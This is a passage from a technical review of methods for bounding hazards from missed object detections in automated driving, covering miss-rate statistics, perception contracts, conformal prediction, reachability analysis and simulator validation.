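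Crowded scenes contribute almost 90% of the bound, although the detector missed a smaller share of cars in them. This is because the sample of 67 crowded frames, with only three misses, leaves the true miss rate very uncertain. If the true rate were 4.5%, the pattern would occur on about one crowded approach in ten million, but at the upper limit of 11% it would occur on one in 500. Collecting more crowded frames would therefore help more than improving the detector in crowds. With 1,479 crowded frames and the same 4.5% miss rate, the total bound would fall to about a ninth of its current value.

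The 11% limit is too low. The case study calculates it with a normal approximation, on the grounds that this is adequate for more than 30 frames. An exact binomial calculation for three misses in 67 frames gives an upper limit of about 15.4%. With this limit, the probability of 14 misses in 55 frames rises from 0.2% to 3.7%, and the total bound becomes about 16 times higher.

The assumption of independence is a bigger problem. *The missing link* accepts it for typical cars but concedes that if the detector misses an unusual-looking car once, it will probably miss it in every later frame. Rain, for instance, might disturb each frame separately, while a reflective car body would disturb all of them. The template does not require independence, because the analyst can choose a different formula for each condition to link the frame rate to the pattern rate, but finding the correct formula is difficult.

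### Why frame rates mislead

Suppose a detector misses a vehicle in 20% of frames, and the hazardous pattern is at least 24 misses in 56 frames, a pattern from Czarnecki and Kuwajima's simulation tests. If the misses are independent, an approach has about 11 of them on average, and the probability of 24 or more is the binomial tail

Σ C(56, k) × 0.2ᵏ × 0.8⁵⁶⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 24 to 56,

which comes to 0.000084, or roughly 8 in 100,000.

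Now suppose the detector misses the vehicle in every frame of one approach in five, perhaps because of fog or an odd paint colour, and never misses it on the other four. It still misses 20% of frames, but the pattern occurs on 20% of approaches, about 2,400 times as often. Counting missed frames cannot distinguish these two detectors.

Even 20% is not the worst case. If the misses always came in groups of exactly 24, the same frame rate would be enough for the pattern to occur on 47% of approaches. In general, for a frame miss rate p,

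P(at least k misses in n frames) ≤ n × p / k,

because every occurrence of the pattern uses up at least k misses. This is a case of Markov's inequality, and it holds however the misses are related. It is too loose to be of much practical use. To guarantee a pattern rate of one in 10,000 in this way, the detector could miss the vehicle in only about one frame in 23,000.

Sorting the test data by condition helps if the analyst picks the right conditions. Suppose one approach in ten takes place in fog, and the detector misses 65% of frames in fog and 15% otherwise. The overall rate is again 20%, but almost every approach in fog has 24 or more misses, so the pattern occurs on about 10% of all approaches. An analyst who tests fog separately will find this. If the cause is something nobody thought to record, such as the shape of a particular trailer, the averages will hide it.

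### Conditions that prove safety and conditions that disprove it

In *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis*, Vaicenavicius, Wiklund and colleagues (2021) argue, without assuming independence, that a car is safe. Their example is a car that drives at constant speed along a single-lane road where stationary objects sometimes appear. As soon as one distance estimate falls below a threshold, the car brakes as hard as the road surface allows until it stops. The perception system produces several estimates between that threshold and the last point where braking can still prevent a collision.

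The car hits the object only if all of these estimates are too long, so the probability of a collision cannot exceed the probability of an error in any single frame. If the estimate in the last frame is too long for one object in 1,000, the car hits at most one object in 1,000, even if errors in the other frames always coincide with it. A low error rate in one frame is therefore *sufficient* for safety.

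To prove that a car is unsafe, an engineer needs a lower bound on the collision rate. Vaicenavicius and colleagues expect errors in neighbouring frames to occur together, so they treat independent errors as the best case that is reasonable to hope for. If errors are independent, a car with four chances to detect each object and a 10% error rate at each chance would hit one object in 10,000. If even this rate is too high, the detector fails a necessary condition for safety, and a less pessimistic analysis would not change that. If the acceptable rate lies between one in 10,000 and one in ten, the per-frame error rates are not enough to determine whether the car is safe.

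By this reasoning, the PointPillars case study has a weakness, because it calculates an upper bound by assuming that misses are independent, while for Vaicenavicius and colleagues that assumption gives a lower bound. Apart from its allowance for sampling error, the figure of one approach in 10,000 is therefore closer to an optimistic estimate of how often the pattern occurs. It can be treated as an upper bound only if someone shows that misses do not cluster.

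The single-frame bound does not carry over to the braking example. The car that Vaicenavicius and colleagues describe needs only one correct estimate, so a collision requires an error in every frame. In the braking example, 19 bad frames out of 150 may be enough to cause a collision, and a low miss rate in one particular frame does not prevent misses in 19 others.

Vaicenavicius and colleagues also show how to combine two sources of uncertainty. Suppose the target is fewer than one collision per 100,000 km. If a road survey shows fewer than one object per 100 km, and tests show fewer than one failure per 1,000 objects, the car meets the target. If each result holds with 95% confidence, both hold with at least 90% confidence, whether or not the two sets of data are independent.

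They calculate how much data a target of one collision per million kilometres would require if the true rates were half the permitted ones. An 80% chance of establishing each limit, with 90% confidence overall, requires 15,922 detector samples and about 26,500 km of road survey, which they consider manageable. The survey counts objects on the road, so the carmaker can reuse it after changing the detector.

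### A frame rate in place of a pattern rate

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* applies ISCaP's stopped-car scenario to YOLOv5, a camera-based detector, using images from the driving dataset BDD100K. The paper's main purpose is to train a monitor that recognises conditions in which the detector is unreliable. The monitor learns rules from 6,127 images, based on weather, road type, time of day and measures of image quality. It sorts the images into ten groups and classifies the detector as unreliable in two of them, one of which is dark, low-contrast images of city streets on clear nights. The study excludes both groups from the conditions in which the car may operate.

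For the other eight groups, the study enters an error rate of 0.23185 into the template. With the same exposure of 0.0022 and a crash rate of 1, this gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, which, taken literally, means a crash every 2.2 km.

Although 23% is high, it is a lower bound on the error rate for a whole approach, and the template requires an upper bound. The study measures how often the detector makes an error in a single image and uses that rate for a whole approach. It counts a single miss as hazardous, and the probability of at least one miss during an approach cannot be lower than the probability of a miss in an average frame. Switching to the pattern of 14 misses in 55 frames does not help, because that pattern would occur on about 40% of approaches if misses were independent and occurred at the 23% rate.

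The figure probably also includes many errors that have nothing to do with a stopped car ahead. In the study's comparison of monitors on separate validation images, hazardous misses occur in only about 0.5% of images. The new monitor catches none of these misses and raises a false alarm on 3% of the images. A neural network trained for the same task catches most of the misses but raises a false alarm on 77% of the images, so a car that relied on it could rarely drive autonomously.

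### How many approaches a test needs

A supplier can record whole approaches and count how many contain the pattern, instead of converting per-frame error rates into pattern rates. The count then reflects any clustering of the misses, whatever causes it.

If the pattern has probability p, the chance that it never occurs in N independent approaches is (1 − p)ᴺ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance is 5%. For large N, it is about 3/N (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 20 is nearly 3. To show that the pattern occurs on fewer than one approach in 10,000, the supplier needs about 30,000 approaches with no occurrences. If it occurs once, the supplier needs about 47,000 in total.

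The limit of one in 100,000 from the earlier example requires 300,000 approaches of 117.5 m each, or about 35,000 km of driving towards stopped vehicles. Demonstrating the crash target of one per million kilometres directly would take 3 million km without a crash, and the carmaker would have to start again after any change that might affect safety. By the same rule, demonstrating the accident rate that Popov and colleagues give for human drivers would take 300,000 hours without an accident. They consider it impractical to rely on test driving alone because a manufacturer can afford only a limited amount before putting a vehicle on sale.

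A detector that only just meets its limit will almost certainly fail such a test. In a test of 3/limit approaches, a detector that produces the pattern at half the permitted rate has a 22% chance of finishing without an occurrence, and one at a tenth of the permitted rate has a 74% chance. A supplier therefore needs either a detector much better than the requirement or a longer test that allows a few occurrences.

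Retraining creates the opposite risk. A detector whose true rate is exactly at the limit passes the test 5% of the time. If a supplier retrains such a detector after each failure without improving its true rate, and tests each version on fresh recordings, the chance that at least one of the first 14 versions passes is more than 50%. The safety case should therefore also report the failed attempts. ISCaP makes it easy to update the argument for a new detector, but this does not make repeated testing more reliable.

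### Counting recordings instead of frames

The rule of three applies only to independent approaches. An engineer may learn little more from a hundred recordings of the same parked van on one afternoon than from a single recording.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, show how much depends on what a tester counts. They train four PointPillars networks on each of two driving datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. When the four networks trained on a dataset disagree about an object or have low confidence in it, the detector treats the detection as uncertain and can reject it. Patel and Jung choose an uncertainty threshold in one condition, such as clear weather, and test whether it still meets a performance target in another, such as rain. The target limits the average share of a frame's accepted detections that are wrong. Each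 test can show that the target is met, show that it is not, or be inconclusive.

Patel and Jung reach a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases when they treat every frame as independent, but in only 5 when they count each continuous recording as one unit. In all 5, the target is met, but only at the loosest limit, which allows 10% wrong detections.

Both evaluations use the KITTI validation set, which has 3,769 frames but only 45 drives, and the nuScenes set, which has 6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each. Consecutive labelled frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same objects from almost the same position. For a limit of 1%, Patel and Jung calculate that choosing a threshold takes at least 299 independent units without a wrong detection, and testing it takes another 368. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 units for the choice alone. They therefore reject the 168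 answers as evidence with a guaranteed error probability. Even the number of recordings may overstate the number of independent units, because some nuScenes scenes come from the same drive and share its weather.

The frame results are still useful as warnings. In one test, a threshold chosen in clear weather let through an average of 9% wrong detections there and 17% in rain. A standard score for how well the uncertainty measure separates right from wrong detections rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a supplier who had checked only this score would have expected the threshold to work in rain.

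The target limits wrong detections but not missed ones, so a detector can meet it by rejecting nearly everything. Thresholds that still met the 1% limit after a change of condition kept at most 29% of the correct detections. Each rejected correct detection is a missed detection for the tracker and planner, so Patel and Jung call for a second target, a minimum share of real cars that must reach the planner. In the braking example, the supplier would have to count missed detections after the rejection step, so that the count includes stopped vehicles that the network finds but the threshold discards.

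## Replacing a learned detector with a set of possible outputs

A count of missed detections leaves out frames where the detector finds the stopped vehicle but gets its distance wrong. To cover those errors, an analyst can replace the detector in the model with a set of outputs it might produce in each situation. The analyst then tries to prove that the car is safe whichever of those outputs the planner receives.

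*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) gives two reasons for reasoning about outputs rather than images. Traditional verification tools need too much computation for realistic networks, and safety properties are hard to define in terms of pixels. For example, the property "the car stops in time" is defined in terms of distance and speed.

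### One distance, many possible reports

Let x be the car's true state, e the conditions around it, such as the lighting, and h(x, e) the output that the sensor and the network produce together. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, define an abstraction of perception as a function M that assigns a set of outputs to each x and e, with

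h(x, e) ∈ M(x, e) for every x and e.

M is then an over-approximation of the detector. If g is the planner and f describes the car's motion, the model's next state can be anything in

{ f(x, g(z)) : z ∈ M(x, e) }.

The real detector's output is one of the values z, so the real car's next state is always one of those the model allows. If no choice of outputs can lead to a collision in the model, the real detector cannot cause one either.

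In the braking example, suppose the true distance is 40 m and the detector may report anything from 36 to 44 m. On a normal approach, the car is travelling at √70, or about 8.4 m/s, at that point and should brake at 1 m/s². If the detector reports 36 m, the planner computes 70 / (2 × 31), or 1.13 m/s², and the car brakes slightly too hard. If it reports 44 m, the planner computes 70 / (2 × 39), or 0.90 m/s². This is below the planner's minimum of 1 m/s², so the car accelerates, as it does for any report above 40 m.

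That sounds alarming, but the car is safe as long as the error never exceeds 4 m. The proof uses the condition

v² ≤ 2(d − 1),

which means that braking at 1 m/s² would stop the car at least 1 m short of the stopped vehicle. The condition holds at the start, where v² is 225 and the right-hand side is 233. If the car accelerates until the two sides are equal, even the longest permitted report, d + 4, makes the planner compute v² / (2(d − 1)), which is exactly 1 m/s². The planner therefore brakes at least that hard, and the condition continues to hold. Apart from an overshoot of about a centimetre due to the 0.1 s time steps, the car always stops at least 1 m short. A condition that stays true in this way is called an *invariant*.

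A missed detection falls outside this set, because the detector then reports the ceiling value, which is more than 117.5 m. If the analyst adds the ceiling value to every set, the model allows a miss in every frame, in which case the car never brakes and therefore crashes. M has no memory, so it cannot express a limit such as "at most 18 misses in 150 frames". The analyst could add a counter of past misses to the state x and exclude the ceiling value from the set once the counter reaches its limit. That limit might have to be lower than 18, because a distance error uses up some of the room the car needs to recover from an interruption.

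### Sets that the controller can tolerate

The proof shows which errors the planner tolerates, but not that the detector's errors stay below 4 m. Hsieh and colleagues build their sets in the same order, first choosing an invariant that holds when perception is perfect. They then divide the possible states into cells and fit a linear formula in each cell that predicts the network's typical output from the true value. This prediction is the centre of the set. An optimisation program finds the distance from the centre to the nearest output that would make the controller break the invariant. The radius is that distance less a small margin for numerical error. In the braking example, if the detector typically overestimated the distance by 1 m, the centre would be d + 1. An overestimate of 5 m can bring the car into contact, so the radius would be just under 4 m.

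The approach was tested on a simulated electric car that keeps to its lane using LaneNet, a network that finds lane markings in camera images. The car's possible states, up to 1.2 m from the lane's centre and up to 15° off its direction, were divided into 40, 80 or 160 cells. Each cell had at least 300 training images, from roads with two, four or six lanes, by day and at dawn. A program checker confirmed that the controller's code preserves the invariant for every output in the sets.

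Hsieh and colleagues then test how often LaneNet's outputs fall inside the sets. With the finest division, the share exceeds 90% in several cells but is close to zero in others, especially where the car is already well centred. This is because their invariant requires that the tracking error never grows. When the error is almost zero, nearly any mistake makes it grow, so the permitted radius shrinks towards zero in the states where the car is safest. A second case study, of a farm robot that drives between rows of crops, shows almost the same pattern.

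These sets are therefore not over-approximations of LaneNet. Hsieh and colleagues do not attempt to prove that the sets contain its outputs. They also warn against treating the measured share as a probability of safety, because the test images may not reflect how often different conditions occur in reality.

Later work by some of the same researchers calls such a set a *perception contract*. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines a contract as a set that contains the detector's outputs in at least part of the relevant environment and preserves the invariant. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) refines contracts using both data and the safety requirement. It applies the method to a 6-dimensional model of an aircraft landing on a runway and a 12-dimensional model of a drone flying through a series of gates. The analysis can find conditions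 under which the flight is safe, as well as conditions that may break the contract, such as a low sun.

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* also uses a contract in reverse at run time. It finds the true states that could have produced the current observation, then uses a risk heuristic to guide the choice among them. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) introduced the *inverse perception contract*, which similarly maps a perceived value to its possible error. If the detector reports 44 m and may be wrong by 4 m, the true distance is between 40 and 48 m. A cautious planner would act on 40 m and never overestimate the distance, but it might stop as much as 13 m from the vehicle ahead instead of 5 m.

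### Permitted sequences for a taxiing aircraft

A contract limits each output separately. In *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) instead compute which *sequences* of outputs are safe, an approach closer to MoSAFE's. Their example is an experimental system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The aircraft must stay within 8 m of the line and point within 35° of the line's direction.

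The method describes the controller and the aircraft as a finite-state machine and lets the network produce any output. An algorithm then works backwards from the error states and removes every sequence of outputs that does not guarantee safety. The remaining sequences form the *weakest assumption*. The modelled aircraft is guaranteed to be safe if and only if the network stays within this assumption. The removed sequences correspond to the exact cause set. The algorithm removes a sequence even if it leads to an error on only some runs, so it avoids the mistake in how MoSAFE's formula handles non-deterministic components.

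In the coarsest model, the network chooses among nine reports. If the aircraft is to the right of the line and pointing further right, three of the nine are acceptable because they all make the controller turn left. The network can then be wrong about either the position or the angle, but not both, without doing harm.

The weakest assumption refers to the aircraft's true position, which the running system does not know. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore compute a second assumption from the reports alone, for use as a monitor. In the coarsest model it has 7 states, compared with 99 for the controller and aircraft together. In the finest model, with 303 possible reports, the numbers are 301 and 92,709, and the computation takes 82 seconds on a laptop. Because the monitor has less information, it has to reject more sequences, so the set it rejects over-approximates the exact cause set. They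 estimate that the probability of TaxiNet violating this assumption tends towards 1 as the journey gets longer, for both a less accurate and a more accurate version of the network. Some of the alarms would be spurious, but the monitor would be of limited use because it would eventually stop almost every aircraft.

### Sets fitted to data

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) models the network in the same case study with probabilities. The study runs TaxiNet on 11,108 images and counts how often the network confuses one state with another. When the aircraft pointed right, the network's output was "right" for 1,017 of 1,972 images, "straight" for 744 and "left" for 211. The model therefore produces these outputs with probabilities of 51.6%, 37.7% and 10.7%. The program PRISM then calculates how likely the aircraft is to leave the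 taxiway, which takes less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps.

The result is an estimate, not an upper bound. Păsăreanu and colleagues also compute confidence intervals to allow for sampling error, but that calculation covers no more than four steps in two hours. It also ignores confusions that never occurred in the data. TaxiNet never reported "right" in the 2,101 images where the aircraft pointed left, but by the rule of three this could still happen up to 0.14% of the time. The model also draws errors independently at each step, so it can underestimate the chance of long runs of errors from causes such as persistent glare.

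*Conformal prediction* uses a sample of the detector's errors to build a set of possible outputs with a stated confidence. The analyst measures the detector's error on n labelled examples, sorts the errors from smallest to largest, and takes the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the next example comes from the same conditions as the sample, its error exceeds this value with probability at most α. With 99 examples and α = 5%, the value is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 4 m, the set for a vehicle 40 m away is the range from 36 to 44 m.

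The 95% applies only to a single frame. Over an approach of 150 frames, the allowed 5% failure probabilities add up to more than 100%, so the sum gives no guarantee for the whole approach. To reach 95% for the approach with this method, the analyst needs α = 1/3,000 in each frame and therefore at least 2,999 examples. If the analyst instead treats each recorded approach as one example and uses its largest error, 19 approaches are enough for 95%, though with so few the bound is the largest error in any of them.

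The most relevant recent work connects such bounds to the motion of the whole system. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) lets the bound vary with the state. For example, a detector may be off by 4 m at long range but only half a metre close up, where a 4 m bound would be needlessly wide. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds its sets from sample runs and derives a safety guarantee. It then checks whether the guarantee holds where the system will operate, rather than assuming that conditions stay the same.

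### Sets with a proof

To prove that a set contains every output, the analyst needs a mathematical description of both the images and the network. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, describe how uncertainty about the state changes the image geometrically. They can then bound the images that a range of states can produce and use existing tools to bound where the system can go. They prove that the method is sound and test it on benchmark control problems.

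The proof covers only the variations that the image model includes. A geometric model can describe how a stopped van grows in the image as the car approaches, but fog or an unusual paint colour requires a different model.

The three kinds of set support different claims:

| How the analyst obtains the set | Over-approximation of the detector? | What the analyst can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Proof from a model of the images | Yes, for the images in the model | No modelled image leads to a collision |
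| Fit to data, with a stated confidence | Only with that confidence | A collision is at most this probable, in conditions like those of the data |
| Choice based on what the controller tolerates | Not without further evidence | The car is safe as long as the detector stays in the set |

The first two claims also require the car to be safe for every output in the set. The last claim is a requirement on the detector, like the limit on missed detections, and a supplier still has to test how often the detector violates it. Păsăreanu and colleagues similarly object that the probabilistic guarantee about perception in the published version of Hsieh's method does not imply a guarantee about the safety of the whole system.

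### How the sets grow over repeated steps

*Reachability analysis* computes all the states that a system can reach from a given start and checks whether any of them is unsafe. When a set of possible outputs replaces the detector, each state can lead to many next states, so the reachable set usually grows with each step. Some of this growth is real, because different detector errors take the car to different places, and the rest comes from the way the analyst stores the set.

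Suppose the car is again travelling at 8.4 m/s, 40 m from the stopped vehicle, and the reported distance may be wrong by up to 4 m in every frame. A simple program might store only the lowest and highest speed and the shortest and longest distance, which form a box. At each step, it computes the range of accelerations that the planner could command anywhere in the box and applies that whole range to every speed in the box.

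After two seconds, the box contains speeds up to 10.4 m/s, although no sequence of permitted reports could bring the car above about 7 m/s. After 3.9 seconds, it contains a collision at about 12 m/s, which the condition v² ≤ 2(d − 1) has already ruled out.

The false alarm occurs because the box no longer records which speed goes with which distance. It includes both a slow car far from the stopped vehicle, which the planner would accelerate, and a fast car close to it, which the planner would brake. At every step, the program applies the slow car's acceleration to the fast car. The invariant avoids this because it links speed to distance. An analyst can also avoid it by splitting the box or storing a more complicated shape, but both require more computation.

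False alarms can also come from the model of the detector. A set that allows any error up to 4 m allows the reported distance to jump from 36 to 44 m between two frames, while a real detector's errors may change more slowly. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2026) measures a similar effect with TaxiNet, using a *shield*, a filter that blocks actions it cannot show to be safe enough. The network's error probabilities are specified only as ranges, and the shield computes an over-approximation of the beliefs the system could hold about its position. To estimate how loose this over-approximation is, the paper compares it with simulated runs in which the error probabilities change at every step and with runs in which they stay fixed. The difference between the two kinds of run indicates how much of the looseness comes from allowing the probabilities to change.

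Guarantees that hold with some probability at each step also weaken over time. The same paper proves a lower bound of (βγ)ᴴ on the probability of staying safe over H steps, where β is the shield's threshold and γ is a second factor of at most 1. With β at 0.9, the highest value in its TaxiNet experiments, the bound is at most 12% after 20 steps. Even if βγ were 0.99, the bound would be 22% after the 150 steps of the braking example. Because these figures are lower bounds, the system may be far safer than they indicate.

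A shield can also run out of permitted actions. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) calls a state "stuck" if it is not unsafe but the shield cannot find a safe action there. Its safety proof assumes no such states occur. A car in a stuck state resembles a detector that fails because of a spurious hazard, but the car must act immediately.

### End-to-end driving networks

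All of these methods except the one based on image models need an output that people can interpret, such as a distance or an angle. An end-to-end system uses one network, or several trained together, to turn sensor data into a driving decision, and it may have no such intermediate output.

Czarnecki and Kuwajima state that MoSAFE's backward derivation still applies to systems that train neural networks together with differentiable versions of classical algorithms. It does not apply to systems made up mainly of neural networks, even modular ones, because their modules exchange latent representations, which are arrays of numbers people cannot interpret. A decoder can extract some of the information in them, such as the positions of vehicles, but not all of it. The network may brake for a vehicle that the decoder does not show, or fail to brake for one that it does, so counting "missed detections"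 at the decoder would prove little.

The first half of their method, which derives hazardous behaviour from the car's motion, applies to any architecture. An engineer can still count the steps in which an end-to-end car fails to brake as intended. But the threshold of 19 depends on the assumption that the car brakes as the model specifies in all the other steps, and that assumption needs separate evidence for an end-to-end network.

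*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that most public work on such systems reports better benchmark results rather than formal guarantees. One recent exception may be *Testing Between the Test Cases* (2026), which claims in its subtitle to prove "End-to-End Steering in Conditions You Never Drove". It cites β-CROWN, a method that computes bounds on a network's output. In outline, such methods start with a range of values for each pixel, compute a range for each neuron, layer by layer, and end with a range that must contain the output.

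A bound like this on the steering command would be a true over-approximation of the network, and nobody would need to interpret the layers in between. But it would cover only one decision, and only for images inside the starting ranges. To prove that a car stays in its lane, an analyst would also have to work out how each command changes the next image, and the reachable set would grow as it does in the braking example.

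According to the survey, practical systems will probably need additional mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car is driving. One could be a separate emergency brake with its own object detector. An analyst could then derive a limit on that detector's missed detections, even if the method cannot analyze the network that normally drives the car.

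## Measuring the spurious hazards

A supplier who has to keep "at least 19 missed detections" rare must also limit how often every harmless sequence that fits the pattern occurs. The added difficulty depends on how many such sequences there are and how often the detector produces them.

Two measures show the extent of these spurious hazards, the flagged sequences outside the exact cause set:

harmless share = (flagged sequences − hazardous sequences) / flagged sequences

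excess factor = P(wider pattern) / P(exact cause set)

The harmless share counts every sequence once, however rarely it occurs. The excess factor weights each sequence by its probability, so it depends on the detector as well as on the pattern.

### Sixty-four sequences

An approach of six frames has only 2⁶ = 64 possible sequences, few enough to classify one by one. Suppose the tracker follows Czarnecki and Kuwajima's rule with c = 1, so that it loses the vehicle in a frame only if the detector misses it in that frame and the one before. The frame before the start counts as missed. Suppose also that a sequence is hazardous if it has two or more frames without a track. Every frame without a track is also a missed detection, so "at least two missed detections" is a sound pattern. It flags 57 sequences, all except the one with no misses and the six with one.

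If a run of misses starts in the first frame, the planner has no track for the whole run. In every later run, the tracker maintains the track through the first missed frame. The number of frames without a track is therefore the number of misses minus the number of later runs. For example, if the detector misses frames 3 and 4, the track is missing only in frame 4, which is harmless. If it also misses frame 1, the track is missing in frames 1 and 4, which is hazardous.

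This table shows the flagged sequences sorted by number of misses. The last column assumes that the detector misses each frame independently with probability 10%.

| Frames missed | Flagged sequences | Hazardous | Spurious | Probability of each sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 14 | 0.0066 |
| 3 | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.00073 |
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.000081 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0.000009 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.000001 |

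A sequence with two misses is hazardous only if the detector misses the first two frames. Every sequence with four or more misses is hazardous, because at most two frames remain to break the misses into separate runs.

Of the 57 flagged sequences, 33 are hazardous and 24 are spurious, a harmless share of 42%. The pattern has a probability of 0.114 and the exact cause set has a probability of 0.015, which gives an excess factor of 7.6. This means that 87% of the approaches the pattern flags are harmless.

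The two measures differ so much because the harmless sequences are more probable. A sequence with two misses is nine times as probable as one with three and 81 times as probable as one with four. The 14 harmless sequences with two misses make up a quarter of the flagged sequences but 80% of the pattern's probability.

A better detector increases the excess factor. If the detector misses 1% of frames instead of 10%, the pattern's probability falls to 0.0015 and the hazard's to 0.00011, so the factor rises to 13.8. As misses become rarer, the factor approaches 15, because nearly all flagged approaches then have exactly two misses, and only one of the 15 possible two-miss sequences is hazardous.

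### Three detectors with the same miss rate

The factor of 7.6 also depends on the assumption that misses are independent. The following three detectors all miss 10% of frames:

| How the misses occur | P(at least two misses) | P(hazard) | Excess factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.114 | 0.015 | 7.6 |
| After a miss, the next frame has a 50% chance of a miss | 0.160 | 0.090 | 1.8 |
| All six frames on one approach in ten, otherwise none | 0.100 | 0.100 | 1 |

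Clustering tightens the bound because it makes the detector more dangerous. The third detector is more than six times as dangerous as the first, but its pattern probability is slightly lower, so a carmaker who chose between them by the bound would pick the more dangerous one. Both figures are valid upper bounds, but one is so much looser than the other that they can't be used to rank the detectors.

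With 150 frames, the excess can be far larger. If a detector misses 10% of frames independently, the pattern of at least 19 misses occurs on about 17% of approaches. With a tracker that bridges nine misses, the exact cause set is then almost entirely the case in which the detector misses the first 19 frames, which has a probability of 10⁻¹⁹. The excess factor is therefore more than 10¹⁸. No real detector behaves like this, because real misses cluster, but an excess factor for the pattern is still meaningful only for a specified detector.

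The share of sequences that are harmless can be calculated without a detector, but it is hardly more informative here, because only about five in a million of the sequences with 19 or more misses lead to 19 or more steps without a track.

An excess factor relative to crashes would be higher again, since the exact cause set also includes braking interruptions that end safely.

In practice the supplier needs the bound because the probability of the exact cause set is unknown. The supplier can estimate the excess factor by taking the recorded approaches that fit the pattern and running each sequence of misses through a model of the tracker and the planner. If 13 out of 100 are hazardous, the excess factor is roughly 7.7. Collecting those 100 is difficult because, if the pattern occurs on one approach in 10,000, it takes about a million approaches.

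### The model against real driving software

Another part of the excess comes from the model's own assumptions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima measured this part by running WISE-ADS, a complete automated driving system, in a high-fidelity simulator. The system has a neural network that detects objects in lidar scans, a tracker based on a Kalman filter (a standard statistical estimator), a rule-based behaviour planner and separate components for planning the path and controlling speed. The simulated car was a 2015 Lincoln MKZ with detailed dynamics, and they had compared its braking with the real car's on a test track.

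They first adjusted their simple model to this system by adding its reaction times and matching its acceleration and braking. The model then classed up to seven missed detections as safe at the start of the approach. If the system had already detected the stopped vehicle, the tracker could bridge nine more misses, so the model classed up to 16 as safe.

To test this, they intercepted the messages between the detector and the tracker and deleted the stopped vehicle from sequences of 23 to 27 consecutive frames, starting at the moment the model identified as most dangerous. They simulated each sequence length 100 times. With 23 misses the car never crashed, with 24 it crashed in 17% of the runs, and with 27 it crashed in all the runs.

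The model's limit was seven frames lower than the simulator's. Excluding the nine frames that the tracker bridges, the simulated car coped with 14 frames without a track, twice as many as the model allowed. Czarnecki and Kuwajima attribute the difference mainly to the model's assumption that the car accelerates as hard as it can whenever it fails to brake. The simulated car accelerated more gently, so it approached the stopped vehicle more slowly and had more room left.

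A difference of seven frames in the threshold can greatly change how often a pattern of misses occurs. An approach without errors takes 56 frames in this scenario, and the model alone would support the pattern "at least 17 misses in 56 frames". If a detector misses 20% of frames independently, that pattern occurs on 4.3% of approaches, about 500 times as often as "at least 24 misses in 56 frames". If the detector instead misses either every frame of an approach or none, the two patterns occur equally often.

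Czarnecki and Kuwajima use the threshold of 24 in their final requirement. This removes much of the excess, but the evidence is different. The limit of 16 follows from a cautious model, whereas the limit of 23 comes partly from 100 runs without a collision. By the 3/N rule, that result is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%. One more missed frame caused crashes in 17% of the runs, so a rate of 1% or 2% at 23 would not be surprising. The bound would not count those crashes because they would fall outside the pattern.

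The timing of the misses is also in doubt, because the most dangerous moment came from the model and depends on the acceleration that the model got wrong. In the earlier braking example, a car that holds its speed during an interruption can crash after 2.96 s without braking if the interruption begins at the worst moment for that car, but only after 3.08 s if it begins at the worst moment for an accelerating car. Testing only the second moment would overestimate the safe length of an interruption by about one frame. The error for WISE-ADS may be smaller or larger, and tests at neighbouring moments would show which.

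The 500 runs also contained only unbroken sequences of misses, because these are the worst arrangement in the model. The requirement covers intermittent misses as well, so it depends on unbroken sequences also being the worst arrangement for the real tracker.

More runs would take little computing time. The 500 took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer, or 54 seconds each. At that speed, 3,000 runs with 23 misses would take 45 hours, and if none ended in a collision, the 3% would fall to 0.1%. Czarnecki and Kuwajima expect that searching through random error sequences, without a model to guide the search, would have needed orders of magnitude more runs.

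### What the excess costs

The first drawback of over-approximation is a stricter target for the detector. Suppose the carmaker accepts a hazard probability of 0.015 in the six-frame example. A detector with independent misses could then miss 10% of frames, but only 3.3% if the supplier has to keep the probability of the whole pattern below 0.015. Likewise, for a limit of one approach in 10,000 in the 56-frame scenario, the threshold of 24 allows a miss rate of about 20%, and the threshold of 17 only about 11%.

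The supplier also needs more test data. Suppose the limit is one approach in 10,000 and the detector produces the hazard on one in 100,000, a tenth of the limit. With an excess factor of 7.6, the pattern occurs on 7.6 approaches in 100,000, just inside the limit. A test of 30,000 approaches, the minimum for this limit, then has only a 10% chance of finishing without the pattern occurring. If the supplier could count only hazardous sequences, the chance would be 74%. To have an 80% chance of demonstrating that the pattern meets its limit, the supplier would have to record about a million approaches.

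If the pattern still occurs too often, Czarnecki and Kuwajima list three remedies. The supplier can improve the detector, or the carmaker can either make later components less sensitive to its errors, for instance with larger safety margins, or keep the car out of conditions where the errors are frequent. If the pattern is loose, any of these remedies may address errors that would have done no harm. For example, a car might have to stay parked in light rain because its detector flickers, even though the tracker filters out the flicker.

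A supplier whose contract covers only the pattern also has more reason to prevent harmless errors than hazardous ones. In the six-frame example with independent misses, preventing every hazardous sequence would lower the pattern's probability only from 0.114 to 0.099, while preventing the 14 harmless sequences with two misses would lower it to 0.022.

### One noise limit for every situation

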